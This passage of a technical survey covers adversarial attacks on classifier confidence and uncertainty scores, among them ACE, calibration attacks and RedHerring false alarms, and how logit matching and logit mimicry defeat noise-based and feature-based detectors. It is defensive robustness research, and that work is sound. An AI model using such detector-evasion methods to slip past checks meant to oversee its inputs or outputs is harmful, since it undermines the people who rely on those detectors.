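A risk-coverage curve shows how well a confidence score ranks predictions. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts at a given threshold, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. With a good score, the risk is low at low coverage and rises to the classifier's overall error rate at full coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In the four-prediction example, the risks at coverages of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25% before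 the attack, and 100%, 50%, 33% and 25% after it. The AURC therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.52.

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. EfficientNetB0, one of the networks they attacked, classified 77.67% of the images correctly both before and after the attack. With full access to the network and an ε of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), ACE raised the network's AURC from 0.069 to 0.553. Almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were then wrong.

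The attack did almost as much damage as possible. In the worst case, a classifier with error rate e ranks all its errors above all its correct predictions. The risk is then 1 up to a coverage of e, and e divided by the coverage after that. The area under this curve is e + e · log(1/e), which is 0.558 for this network.

At an ε of 0.0005, the AURC was still 0.292. But this ε is about an eighth of one brightness step, and an ordinary image file would round such a change away, so the attacker would have to feed unrounded values straight into the network.

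ACE also worked when the attacker could see only the target network's predicted labels. In those tests, the attacker computed the gradient on ten substitute ResNet50 networks. At an ε of 0.005, the AURC of EfficientNetB0 rose to 0.185. The AURC of a separate ResNet50, which resembled the substitutes more closely, rose from 0.070 to 0.437.

### Pushing every score in one direction

An attacker who does not know the true labels can raise or lower the confidence of every input. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, wrote both attacks as one problem. If U(x) is any measure of uncertainty, such as the entropy, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that minimises

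γ · U(x + δ)

Setting γ = 1 gives an overconfidence attack, which gets errors and unfamiliar inputs past the detector. Setting γ = −1 gives an underconfidence attack, which makes the system reject good predictions and can overwhelm the people who review the rejections.

Ledda and colleagues implemented only the overconfidence attack. Their most effective version increased the probability of the class that was already most likely. This lowered uncertainty and strengthened the existing label, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not decline. They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned, and attacked only the unfamiliar images. Without an attack, the uncertainty scores separated the two groups adequately. As the perturbation budget grew towards 8/255, the systems began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

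### Four attacks on calibration

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores, but some systems also use their values. A doctor who reads "90%" may expect the prediction to be right nine times in ten. A classifier is calibrated if that holds at every level of confidence. To measure how far it falls short, the tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

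ECE = Σₛ (nₛ / N) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

Here nₛ is the number of predictions in bin s and N is the total. With bins of width 0.1, the attack raises the ECE of the four predictions in the first example from 0.28 to 0.53.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks on this measure. All of them must leave the predicted class k unchanged.

- The underconfidence attack minimises pₖ − maxⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ, the lead of the predicted class over its nearest rival.
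- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones. This is ACE's rule, applied over many steps.
- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each input and moves the confidence towards it. The resulting scores look less extreme but mean very little.

An attacker who leaves the predictions unchanged can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the classifier's accuracy and K is the number of classes. To reach this limit, the attacker lowers the confidence of correct predictions to 1/K and raises the confidence of wrong ones to 1. The correct predictions then contribute q(1 − 1/K) to the ECE, and the wrong ones contribute 1 − q.

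The table gives the ECE for two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (object photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The attacker could only send queries and read the returned probabilities.

| Dataset and network | No attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
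| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The maximum attack on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 took an average of 73 queries per image. It reached an ECE of 0.606, well below the ceiling of 0.991. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of steps they allowed.

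A low ECE does not show that a confidence-based detector still works. The overconfidence attack looks harmless by this measure, and it lowers the ECE in four of the six rows. These classifiers are right at least 88% of the time, so confidence close to 100% is nearly justified on average. But the attack raised ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 to 99.6%, so a detector with a threshold of 0.9, for example, would accept nearly all the images, including most of the 12% that the network misclassifies.

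An attacker typically needs fewer queries to lower confidence than to raise it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence near 90%, lowering it by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries with ResNet-50 and 20 with ViT. Attempts to raise it by the same amount took 36.5 queries with ResNet-50 and 884 with ViT. The softmax function explains part of the difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% reduces the logit margin by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% increases it by 2.4.

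### False alarms as the goal

Attackers can also target the people who respond to a detector's alarms. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) considers a website where a classifier screens posts, a detector looks for signs that someone has altered a post to fool the classifier, and a moderator checks every alarm. The attack sets off the detector while the classifier's prediction stays correct. Moderators lose time repeatedly checking correct predictions, and may stop trusting the detector or switch it off.

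The attacker adds words to the text, starting next to the word whose removal would most reduce the classifier's confidence. A language model generates candidate words to insert there, and the attacker keeps the first one that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. If none does, the attacker inserts the candidate that moves the detector's score furthest and continues elsewhere in the text. The attacker needs the labels and confidence scores of both systems, but not access to their internals.

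FGWS, one of the three detectors that Rusert attacked, replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence then falls by more than 0.05. An attacker can trigger this alarm by inserting a rare word that supports the correct label, because the confidence falls when the detector replaces that word.

Rusert tested the attack on four datasets of news articles and film reviews, with three classifiers for each. Detection accuracy, measured as the share of texts that raised no alarm, fell by an average of 62 percentage points for FGWS and 39 for each of the other two detectors, WDR and UAPAD. When the DistilBERT classifier was tested on IMDB film reviews, FGWS raised an alarm on 13.5% of the original texts and 90.9% of the altered ones. The classifier's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 98.9%.

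These figures count every alarm as a mistake because the alteration did not fool the classifier, even though an attacker had altered the text. They also don't measure whether moderators lose trust.

Rusert's remedy needs no retraining. It overrules the detector when the classifier is confident, and restores detection accuracy to as much as 80%. In its simplest form, with D(x) = 1 for an alarm and a confidence limit c, the rule is

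flag x only if D(x) = 1 and MSP(x) < c

An attacker who wants a wrong prediction accepted now needs only an MSP of at least c. If c is 0.9 and an altered post gets the wrong label with an MSP of 0.93, the system accepts it whatever D(x) is, so even a perfect detector would not help. With images, an attacker can reach that confidence by moving the input further past the decision boundary, as Carlini and Wagner's parameter κ allows. This may be harder with text, where the attacker has to find suitable words. An attacker who still wants false alarms can also choose words that keep the label correct but hold the confidence just below c.

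### Defences

Defenders have tried adversarial training, averaging several networks, rescaling the scores and detecting the altered inputs. The table gives the AURC on ImageNet under ACE when the attacker has full access.

| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Ten ResNet50s, averaged | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
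| EfficientNetB0, adversarially trained | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.570 |

Averaging and adversarial training both roughly halved the AURC at the tiny budget, but neither helped much at the larger one. Galil and El-Yaniv still found ensembles more resilient than single networks. In 2023, however, Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they compared, because the attack reduced the disagreement among five networks to about a hundredth of what remained in a single network with random units switched off. The first study measured how well confidence ranked the predictions, while the second measured the fall in uncertainty, which can be large without changing the ranking if it affects every input alike. The studies also used different datasets and attacks, so it remains unclear how much an ensemble helps.

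Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples do worse against calibration attacks. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, Obadinma and colleagues found that the AUROC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.998 for a standard query-based attack to 0.894 for the maximum miscalibration version. For SpectralDefense, which uses frequency patterns, it fell from 1.00 to 0.716. However, SpectralDefense kept an AUROC of 0.99 on traffic signs when the attacker used PGD. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors, so an adaptive attacker could do better.

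Rescaling the scores can improve calibration after an attack, but it cannot change the risk-coverage curve if it preserves their order. If errors had the highest scores before, they still do afterwards. Temperature scaling, the usual method, divides all the logits by a constant fitted to normal data. It improved ResNet-50's calibration on normal CIFAR-100 images, but the ECE after the maximum attack was 0.643, no better than without it. Obadinma and colleagues proposed compression scaling, which moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range, and this cut the ECE after the attack to 0.218. It works because most predictions are correct and the attack had made them underconfident.

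Adversarial training, which changes the network itself, reduced the ECE after the attack from 0.606 to 0.431 in the same test, but accuracy fell from 88% to 79%. Training on calibration attacks instead reduced the ECE only to 0.504, with an accuracy of 84%. Three networks from a public ranking of robust models had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but they were only 62% to 69% accurate and were poorly calibrated even without an attack.

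Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, are more optimistic. They argue that a network trained to keep its label under attack also keeps inputs away from the boundary, where an underconfidence attack has to take them. They add that such networks are less confident to begin with, which makes an overconfidence attack harder. For two classes, if z is the true probability of a class and β is how far an attacker can shift the output, their model of adversarial training gives the prediction

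α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network predicts 0.74. The derivation assumes unlimited data and training that reaches equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide for research rather than a final theory.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks by measuring the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could give each prediction. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average range was 0.34 to 0.92 out of a possible 2.30, excluding one network whose gradients they considered unreliable. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it was 1.35 to 2.27 out of 6.91. They did not test any ordinarily trained networks for comparison, relying instead on their 2023 results, in which the attack completely broke undefended networks.

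This need not contradict the ACE result, because the adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 came from a project that used adversarial examples to improve image recognition, whereas the 23 networks came from the public ranking of robust models. A network that resists label changes can still be vulnerable to attacks on its confidence. Ledda and colleagues used entropy to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes, then ran an overconfidence attack on the unfamiliar ones. For five of the six networks they tested, the AUROC fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68. For the sixth it fell from 0.840 to 0.348, which means the unfamiliar images usually had lower entropy than the familiar ones. This network started out underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the same kind of attack on those images had made it look better calibrated, shrinking the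 average gap between its accuracy and its confidence from 0.15 to 0.04.

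## Does the way scores react to noise expose an attack?

An attacker can often choose a classifier's confidence score at a single input almost freely, but defenders hope that the attacker cannot also control how the score behaves at nearby inputs. The detector makes several copies of an image, adds a little random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. If the image is normal, the scores should change little, because the classifier learned from many similar images. If an attacker searched for one precise pattern of pixel changes that produces a wrong answer, the noise may disrupt that pattern and lower the wrong answer's score.

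Some earlier defences added noise to an image and classified the noisy version, hoping to recover the correct label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, explain why this usually fails. When they added noise to attacked CIFAR-10 images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class besides the wrong label, but it never became the largest. They therefore measured how noise changed the logits instead of relying on the label.

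### The odds test

Let y be the class that the classifier predicts for an image x, and let i be any other class. The test uses the difference between their logits:

dᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)

This equals log(pᵢ / p_y), the logarithm of the odds of class i against class y, which explains the test's name. It is negative because y has the largest logit. The test then works as follows:

1. Add random noise η to the image many times and compute the average change in the difference, gᵢ(x) = average of [dᵢ(x + η) − dᵢ(x)].
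2. Subtract μ_y,ᵢ, the mean change for normal training images of class y, and divide by σ_y,ᵢ, the standard deviation of the change over those images and individual noise draws. Call the result Gᵢ(x).
3. Flag the image if Gᵢ(x) reaches the threshold τ_y,ᵢ for any class i.

Each pair of classes needs its own mean, deviation and threshold because the classifier confuses some pairs more easily than others. Noise may move a normal picture of a dog some way towards "cat" but hardly at all towards "truck".

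Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" with logits of 9 for dog, 4 for cat and 1 for truck. The MSP is 0.993, so a confidence threshold would accept the image. Adding noise to the image changes the average logits to 7, 6 and 1. The label is still "dog", but the cat–dog difference has risen by 4, from −5 to −1, and the truck–dog difference has risen by 2, from −8 to −6. If normal dog images show a mean change of 0.5 for both pairs, with a standard deviation of 1, the standardised changes are 3.5 for cat and 1.5 for truck. With a threshold of 2 for each pair, the test flags the image because the change for cat exceeds the threshold.

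The defender can also use the standardised changes to correct the label, replacing it with the class whose change exceeds its threshold by the most, which is "cat" here. Roth and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the standardised changes to do this. With a WideResNet, a standard image network, this classifier labelled 92.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.0% of clean ones.

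The test depends on the logits being curved functions of the pixels. If they were linear, zero-mean noise would leave the differences between them unchanged on average for every image, and the test could not tell attacked images from clean ones. For the test to work, an attacked image has to lie on a narrow peak, where the wrong class's lead falls in most directions.

Roth and colleagues found signs of such peaks in CIFAR-10 networks. When they plotted the probability of the true class around attacked images, the wrong class occupied a narrow cone surrounded by the true class. The distance from an attacked image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset, so noise could plausibly bring back the original class rather than some other one. Attacked images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than normal images, with an average L2 distance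 of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary did not set them apart.

### What the first tests found

Roth and colleagues report that the test had a TPR of 99.1% at an FPR of 0.2% on the WideResNet against ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2/255, the TPR was at least 99.6% and the FPR at most 1.9%. Detection stayed almost constant as the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 1,000. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the test caught 91.6% of images made by Carlini and Wagner's attack, at an FPR of 4.8%.

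These results compared well with feature squeezing, an earlier detector that checks whether a prediction changes after the defender smooths an image or reduces its colour depth. Its designers reported a TPR of 55% against PGD on CIFAR-10, at an FPR just under 5%.

Roth and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew about the test. At each step of PGD, this attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, using the same kind of noise as the detector, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. This worked better than following gradients through the test itself, which they had also tried.

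| CIFAR-10 network | TPR, ordinary PGD | FPR | TPR, noise-averaged PGD | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% | 81.3% | 4.1% |

They concluded that even an attacker aware of the defence could not evade the detector. Their own results make this doubtful. On the WideResNet, the test missed 28.6% of the attacked images, while the undefended network classified only 2.8% of them correctly. So between about 26% and 29% of the attacked images both fooled the network and evaded the test. That is far below the attacker's success rate without a detector, but an attacker who can try several images would soon get one through. A better attack succeeded much more often.

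### Why averaging over noise was not enough

Tramèr and colleagues included the odds test among the thirteen defences they broke, and began by splitting its statistic into two scores. Leaving out the standardisation, they write

gᵢ(x) = s₁ + s₂

where s₁ is the average of zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η), and s₂ is z_y(x) − zᵢ(x). The score s₂ is the predicted class's lead over class i without noise, and s₁ is minus its average lead with noise. Their sum is the amount by which the lead falls when the detector adds noise. In the dog example, the lead over "cat" falls from 5 to 1, so s₂ is 5, s₁ is −1 and the sum is 4.

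An image can fail the test because its lead with noise is too small or because its lead without noise is too large. The invented numbers below show how different attacks fail it for one reason or the other.

| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | 0.1 | −2 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary PGD | 25 | 12 | 13 |
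| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Attack that copies a normal image's leads | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The attack that stops at the boundary has a tiny lead, which noise easily reverses. Ordinary PGD keeps widening the lead, so noise can reduce it by much more. Averaging PGD over noise makes the label more stable. In the table, a lead of 22 survives the noise, but the test still flags the image because the lead has fallen by 8. The averaged loss rewards large leads with and without noise, while the test checks only the difference between them, and more steps or noise samples cannot fix that mismatch.

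Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave the attacked image an ordinary amount of confidence. For each class t, they picked one normal image xₜ and recorded its logits. They then took an image from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

within the usual budget of 8/255. This is logit matching. An image that copies the logits of a normal "cat" image gets the label "cat", along with an ordinary MSP, margin, entropy and energy, because all of these depend only on the logits.

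On CIFAR-10, with the defence's published code, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the odds test caught only 17% of the attacked images. Those images had logits that looked normal but moved too much under noise. A stronger version of the test used ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies per image but caught only 10%. More checks produce more false alarms, so each check has to be more lenient to keep the overall FPR the same.

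Averaging the matching objective over noise as well reduced detection to 0%, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time. Roth and colleagues had used the same averaging, but their attack was detected 71.4% of the time. The matching objective made the difference because it aimed for normal logits instead of the largest possible error.

Copying logits may not work on every classifier. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier work found it hard to give an image another class's logits when the network was adversarially trained. They leave open how well the odds test would work on such a network, and whether an attacker could find a better objective. Combining the test with adversarial training would reduce accuracy somewhat. In Roth and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained WideResNet classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary one.

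### Logit mimicry

Hosseini and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack, which they called logit mimicry. It copies the average behaviour of a whole class instead of the logits of one image. The attacker first computes two profiles for each class t from normal images of that class:

- mₜ, the average of their logits without noise;
- nₜ, the average of their logits with noise.

The attacker then searches within the budget for an image x′ that is close to both profiles. With D as a measure of distance between two sets of logits, the loss has the form

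D( z(x′), mₜ ) + D( z(x′ + η), nₜ )

The first term gives the image the right label and an ordinary confidence. The second makes its logits respond to noise as a normal image's would.

The definition of the odds test shows why this should work. Suppose the attacker matches both profiles exactly, so that z(x′) = mₜ and the average of z(x′ + η) is nₜ. The average change in the difference between class i and class t is then

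gᵢ(x′) = (nₜ,ᵢ − nₜ,ₜ) − (mₜ,ᵢ − mₜ,ₜ)

This change equals μₜ,ᵢ, the average change the defender calculated for normal images of class t. The test subtracts μₜ,ᵢ, so every standardised change Gᵢ is exactly 0, and the test accepts the image as long as the thresholds are above zero. An attacker does not need a perfect match, because the thresholds must allow for variation among normal images.

Hosseini and colleagues tested logit mimicry on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 and a budget of 8/255. They attacked the odds test and their own version of it, which replaced the fixed statistical rule with a trained classifier. Their version detected ordinary attacks better than the original, but under logit mimicry neither detector had a TPR above 2.2% at an FPR of 5%. Both therefore flagged attacked images less often than normal ones. This makes sense because the attack aims for the average of each class,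 while many normal images lie far from that average.

### Training the detector on the new attack

An attack that aims for class averages might leave a detectable pattern, such as logits that are too typical. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by training a detector on mimicry examples. It reached a TPR of 62.7%, so the examples differed from normal images in some way the detector could learn, but it still missed more than a third of the attacks it had trained on.

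The attacker then added this detector to the objective, and the TPR fell to 1.7%. Hosseini and colleagues went on to repeat the exchange, retraining the detector on the attacks that evaded it and then attacking it again. After 25 rounds of retraining, the TPR was 2.9%. Each round taught the detector about the previous attack, but the attacker could still find other images with acceptable logits. (Some later verifiers train against adaptive attacks throughout.)

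Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This conclusion is broader than their experiments support, because they tested only one ordinarily trained network, one dataset with ten classes and one budget. They also retrained their detector without success, but this shows only that one way of training one kind of detector failed. A different network might give the attacker less control over its logits, as adversarially trained networks appear to do.

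There is still reason to expect the result to hold for many ordinary networks, because the attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image and has to match only ten average logits without noise and ten with noise. An ImageNet classifier has a thousand logits, but its images also have far more pixels. This counting argument doesn't prove that a match exists within a small budget, but it suggests that a defender who relies on an ordinary network's logits should assume an attacker can copy them until a strong test shows otherwise.

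In both breaks, the attacker also had full access to the network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that nobody had yet studied how well the odds test works against an attacker who can only send queries. This attacker cannot compute the gradient of the matching loss directly, and would have to estimate it or attack a substitute network.

### Consistency under mild changes to the image

Random noise is only one of the changes a defender can make. Kalita and Singh tested six: rotating the image by two degrees, raising its brightness, raising its contrast, adding noise, blurring it and compressing it as a JPEG file. For each image, they measured the share of changes that left the label the same, called label stability (LS), and the average absolute change in MSP, called confidence deviation (CD). The consistency score is

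CS = ½ · LS + ½ · (1 − CD)

If five of the six changes keep the label and the MSP moves by 0.10 on average, the score is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.867. A higher score means a more stable prediction, and the detector flags low scores as suspicious.

On normal images, this extra work adds very little. Kalita and Singh explain why with an inequality. Let γ be the logit margin of the unaltered image, and let Δ be the list of changes in its logits after, say, a blur. A rival can overtake the predicted class only if the fall in the predicted class's logit plus the rise in the rival's logit adds up to at least γ. Two entries of Δ can add up to at most √2 times its length, so the label can change only if

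γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

If the margin is 3 and the blur lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1, the right-hand side is √2 × √2 = 2, and the label stays the same.

A label change therefore depends on the margin, which the defender already knows from the original image, and on how far the logits move. Consistency can add information about errors only if the logits of misclassified images move differently from those of correctly classified images with the same margin. In 84 tests on normal data, the size of the movement separated correct from incorrect predictions among images with similar margins with an AUROC of 0.515, which is close to chance. In the comparison where MSP detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.876, the consistency score reached 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

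An attack changes this because it falsifies the margin. Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would then do better than confidence. They tested this with the ordinary PGD attacks that had inverted the MSP detector. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
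| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of internal features, all six changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score beat MSP in every run at every budget. The best-performing score in the table measured how far the changes moved the network's internal features rather than its output.

The noise-only row seems to contradict Roth and colleagues, who detected nearly all PGD images with noise. The results probably differ because the two methods measure different quantities. PGD drives the MSP so close to 1 that mild noise hardly changes it, even if the logits move a lot. If the top class's logit lead falls from 25 to 12, the odds test measures a change of 13, while the label stays the same and the MSP stays at about 1. A score based on labels and probabilities would therefore hardly change. Kalita and Singh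 also used weak noise, with a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range, and only one noisy copy per image.

Consistency helped on some unattacked images too. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by strong noise, the networks were far too confident, and a consistency score based on blurring alone detected their errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after a blur probably depended on the noise. But when Kalita and Singh trained a combination of consistency and confidence scores on other kinds of corruption, it gained almost nothing on noise, so a defender would need labelled examples of such noise in advance.

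### An attacker who also aims for consistency

Kalita and Singh then tested an attacker who knew the six changes. The attacker used the same kind of weighted objective as in the attack on TriScore, but λ now weighted a penalty that grew when a changed copy of the image moved away from the attacked image's label or confidence. They ran the attack for 20 steps against four of the networks.

| Budget | λ | Predictions changed | AUROC, clean against attacked | AUROC for errors among attacked images |
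|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

At 4/255, raising λ to 5 cut the detector's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09, so attacked images usually looked more stable than clean ones. But only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction, and the AUROC covers all the attacked images. Most of the apparent evasion therefore came from images that the attack had made more stable without making the classifier wrong.

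The last column supports this reading. Among the attacked images, the consistency score still separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at every λ, compared with at most 0.50 for MSP. The few images that fooled the classifier tended to be less stable than the rest. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attack could fool the network or keep an image stable, but could rarely do both.

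The trade-off may come from the attack rather than the detector. A large fixed λ can hold the search near the starting image, as it did against TriScore. Kalita and Singh tried only 0, 1 and 5, so the best value could lie between these. They did not alternate between the two goals, as selective gradient descent does. They also did not match the logits of a normal image under all six changes, the approach that defeated the odds test. They say that a stronger attack might break the trade-off, and they do not claim robustness.

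The table also omits the joint success rate at a fixed FPR, so it does not show how many of the changed predictions would pass the threshold. The column for errors suggests that successful attacks are easier to catch than the overall AUROC implies, but it compares them with other attacked images, not with the clean images used to set the threshold.

The same inequality also gives a guarantee against label changes. For each image in a separate set, the defender computes √2 times the largest movement of the logits under the six changes, then picks a value q that, for example, only about 5% of these results exceed. If a new image's margin is above q, the defender certifies that the six changes will not alter its label. For new images from the same source, the probability that the defender certifies an image and one of the changes then flips its label is at most 5%. The guarantee held in all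 84 runs, although the defender could certify only 23% of images on average.

This guarantee does not help against an attacker, because it assumes that the new image comes from the same distribution as the others, and an image chosen by an attacker does not. The certificate also depends only on the margin of the image it receives, so a PGD attack that produces a very large margin makes the image easier to certify. A certified label is unlikely to change under a mild rotation or blur, but it can still be wrong.

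### Looking for the lowest score nearby

Random noise and mild edits sample only a few of the points around an image. A detector can instead search for the nearby point where the classifier is least confident. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this search, called PRO, to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are unlike the classifier's training data. They argue that small changes reduce the classifier's confidence more on OOD images than on familiar ones.

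Let g(x) be any confidence score, such as MSP. PRO takes K small steps of size a in the direction that lowers the score,

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − a · sign(∇g(xₜ₋₁))

and returns the lowest score along the way, including that of the original image. This is the attacker's method in the defender's hands. PRO keeps the lowest score because a step can overshoot and make the classifier more confident. If a familiar image and an unfamiliar one both have an MSP of 0.95, and the search lowers them to 0.93 and 0.70, a threshold of 0.90 separates two images that MSP alone could not.

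The method works best if familiar images keep their confidence during the search, so Chen and colleagues recommend robust networks. They assume that the average worst-case loss on familiar images, over all changes within a given limit, is below E. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the true class, and the MSP is at least p. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the lowest MSP within that limit is then above exp(−E), which is about 0.82 when E = 0.2. The bound guards against false alarms on familiar images, but it does not restrict the confidence of unfamiliar or attacked ones.

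The table shows the average share of images that each score missed across six OOD datasets, with the threshold set to reject 5% of normal CIFAR-10 images. GEN is a generalised form of entropy. The robust network comes from a public ranking of networks that resist corruptions such as noise and blur.

| Network | MSP | MSP with PRO | GEN | GEN with PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.2% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
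| Robust | 32.9% | 26.4% | 42.9% | 19.8% |

The direction of the search matters. ODIN, an older method that changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence, missed 63.8% on the ordinary network, because it also raises the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. PRO did not help everywhere. On the ordinary network, MSP with PRO missed 28.7% of the handwritten digits, compared with 23.6% for MSP alone. PRO made little difference on CIFAR-100 and was not among the best methods on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues found that the same small change moves the scores of familiar images further in networks with more classes, which removes the difference that PRO relies on.

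In the main experiments, the OOD images are unaltered pictures from other datasets, and no attacker tries to evade PRO. To evade it, an attacker would need an image whose score stays high throughout the region that PRO searches, which is harder than raising the score at one point. But the defender has to keep the search small, because a larger one would also lower the scores of normal images, while the attacker can use the full perturbation budget to move further into a confident region.

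Ordinary PGD may already do this. Roth and colleagues found that their attacked images were, on average, further from the nearest decision boundary than normal ones. They measured the shortest route to the boundary rather than the effect of random noise, and PRO searches for a similar route. On a network like theirs, PRO could therefore lower the scores of normal images more than those of attacked ones.

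## Do statistics of the network's internal features resist better than its scores?

In Kalita and Singh's tests, the measure that best separated attacked images from clean ones was how far the network's internal features moved, not how its output changed. Features are the numbers that a hidden layer passes to the next layer. The last hidden layer often has several hundred features, which the final layer reduces to one logit per class, so two images with very different features can have the same logits. A defender who knows where the features of normal images usually lie may therefore still detect an attacked image with ordinary scores.

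Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) write in *AEGIS* that researchers turned to internal features because attackers had learned to cause errors while keeping confidence high. They add that feature-based methods often work less well on deeper networks and more complex data.

### Density near the training images

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, which researchers call the data manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that an attacker who changes the label without changing what a person sees must push the image off this manifold. To test for that, their detector compares the image's features with those of training images from the predicted class t:

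density(x) = (1/Nₜ) · Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

Here φ(x) is the list of features in the last hidden layer, and the sum runs over the Nₜ training images of class t. Each training image contributes almost 1 if its features are close to those of x and almost 0 if they are far away. The detector flags an image if this kernel density estimate is too low.

With a bandwidth of σ = 1 and three training images, a normal image whose features lie at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from theirs has a density of 0.42. An attacked image at distances of 2, 2.5 and 3 has a density of 0.007. The bandwidth sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. If it is too small, the estimate has gaps between the training images, and if it is too large, it blurs real differences.

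Feinman and colleagues expected the density to miss attacked images that lie close to the wrong class's training images, so they added a second signal, the spread of the network's predictions when random units are switched off. On CIFAR-10, they ran an attack similar to PGD for many steps past the decision boundary. The density fell for 98.8% of the images, but the spread rose for only 4%, so by this measure the network seemed more certain about most attacked images than about the originals. A detector trained on both signals had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10 over a mixture of attacks, none of which was designed to evade it.

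### Distance from the class average

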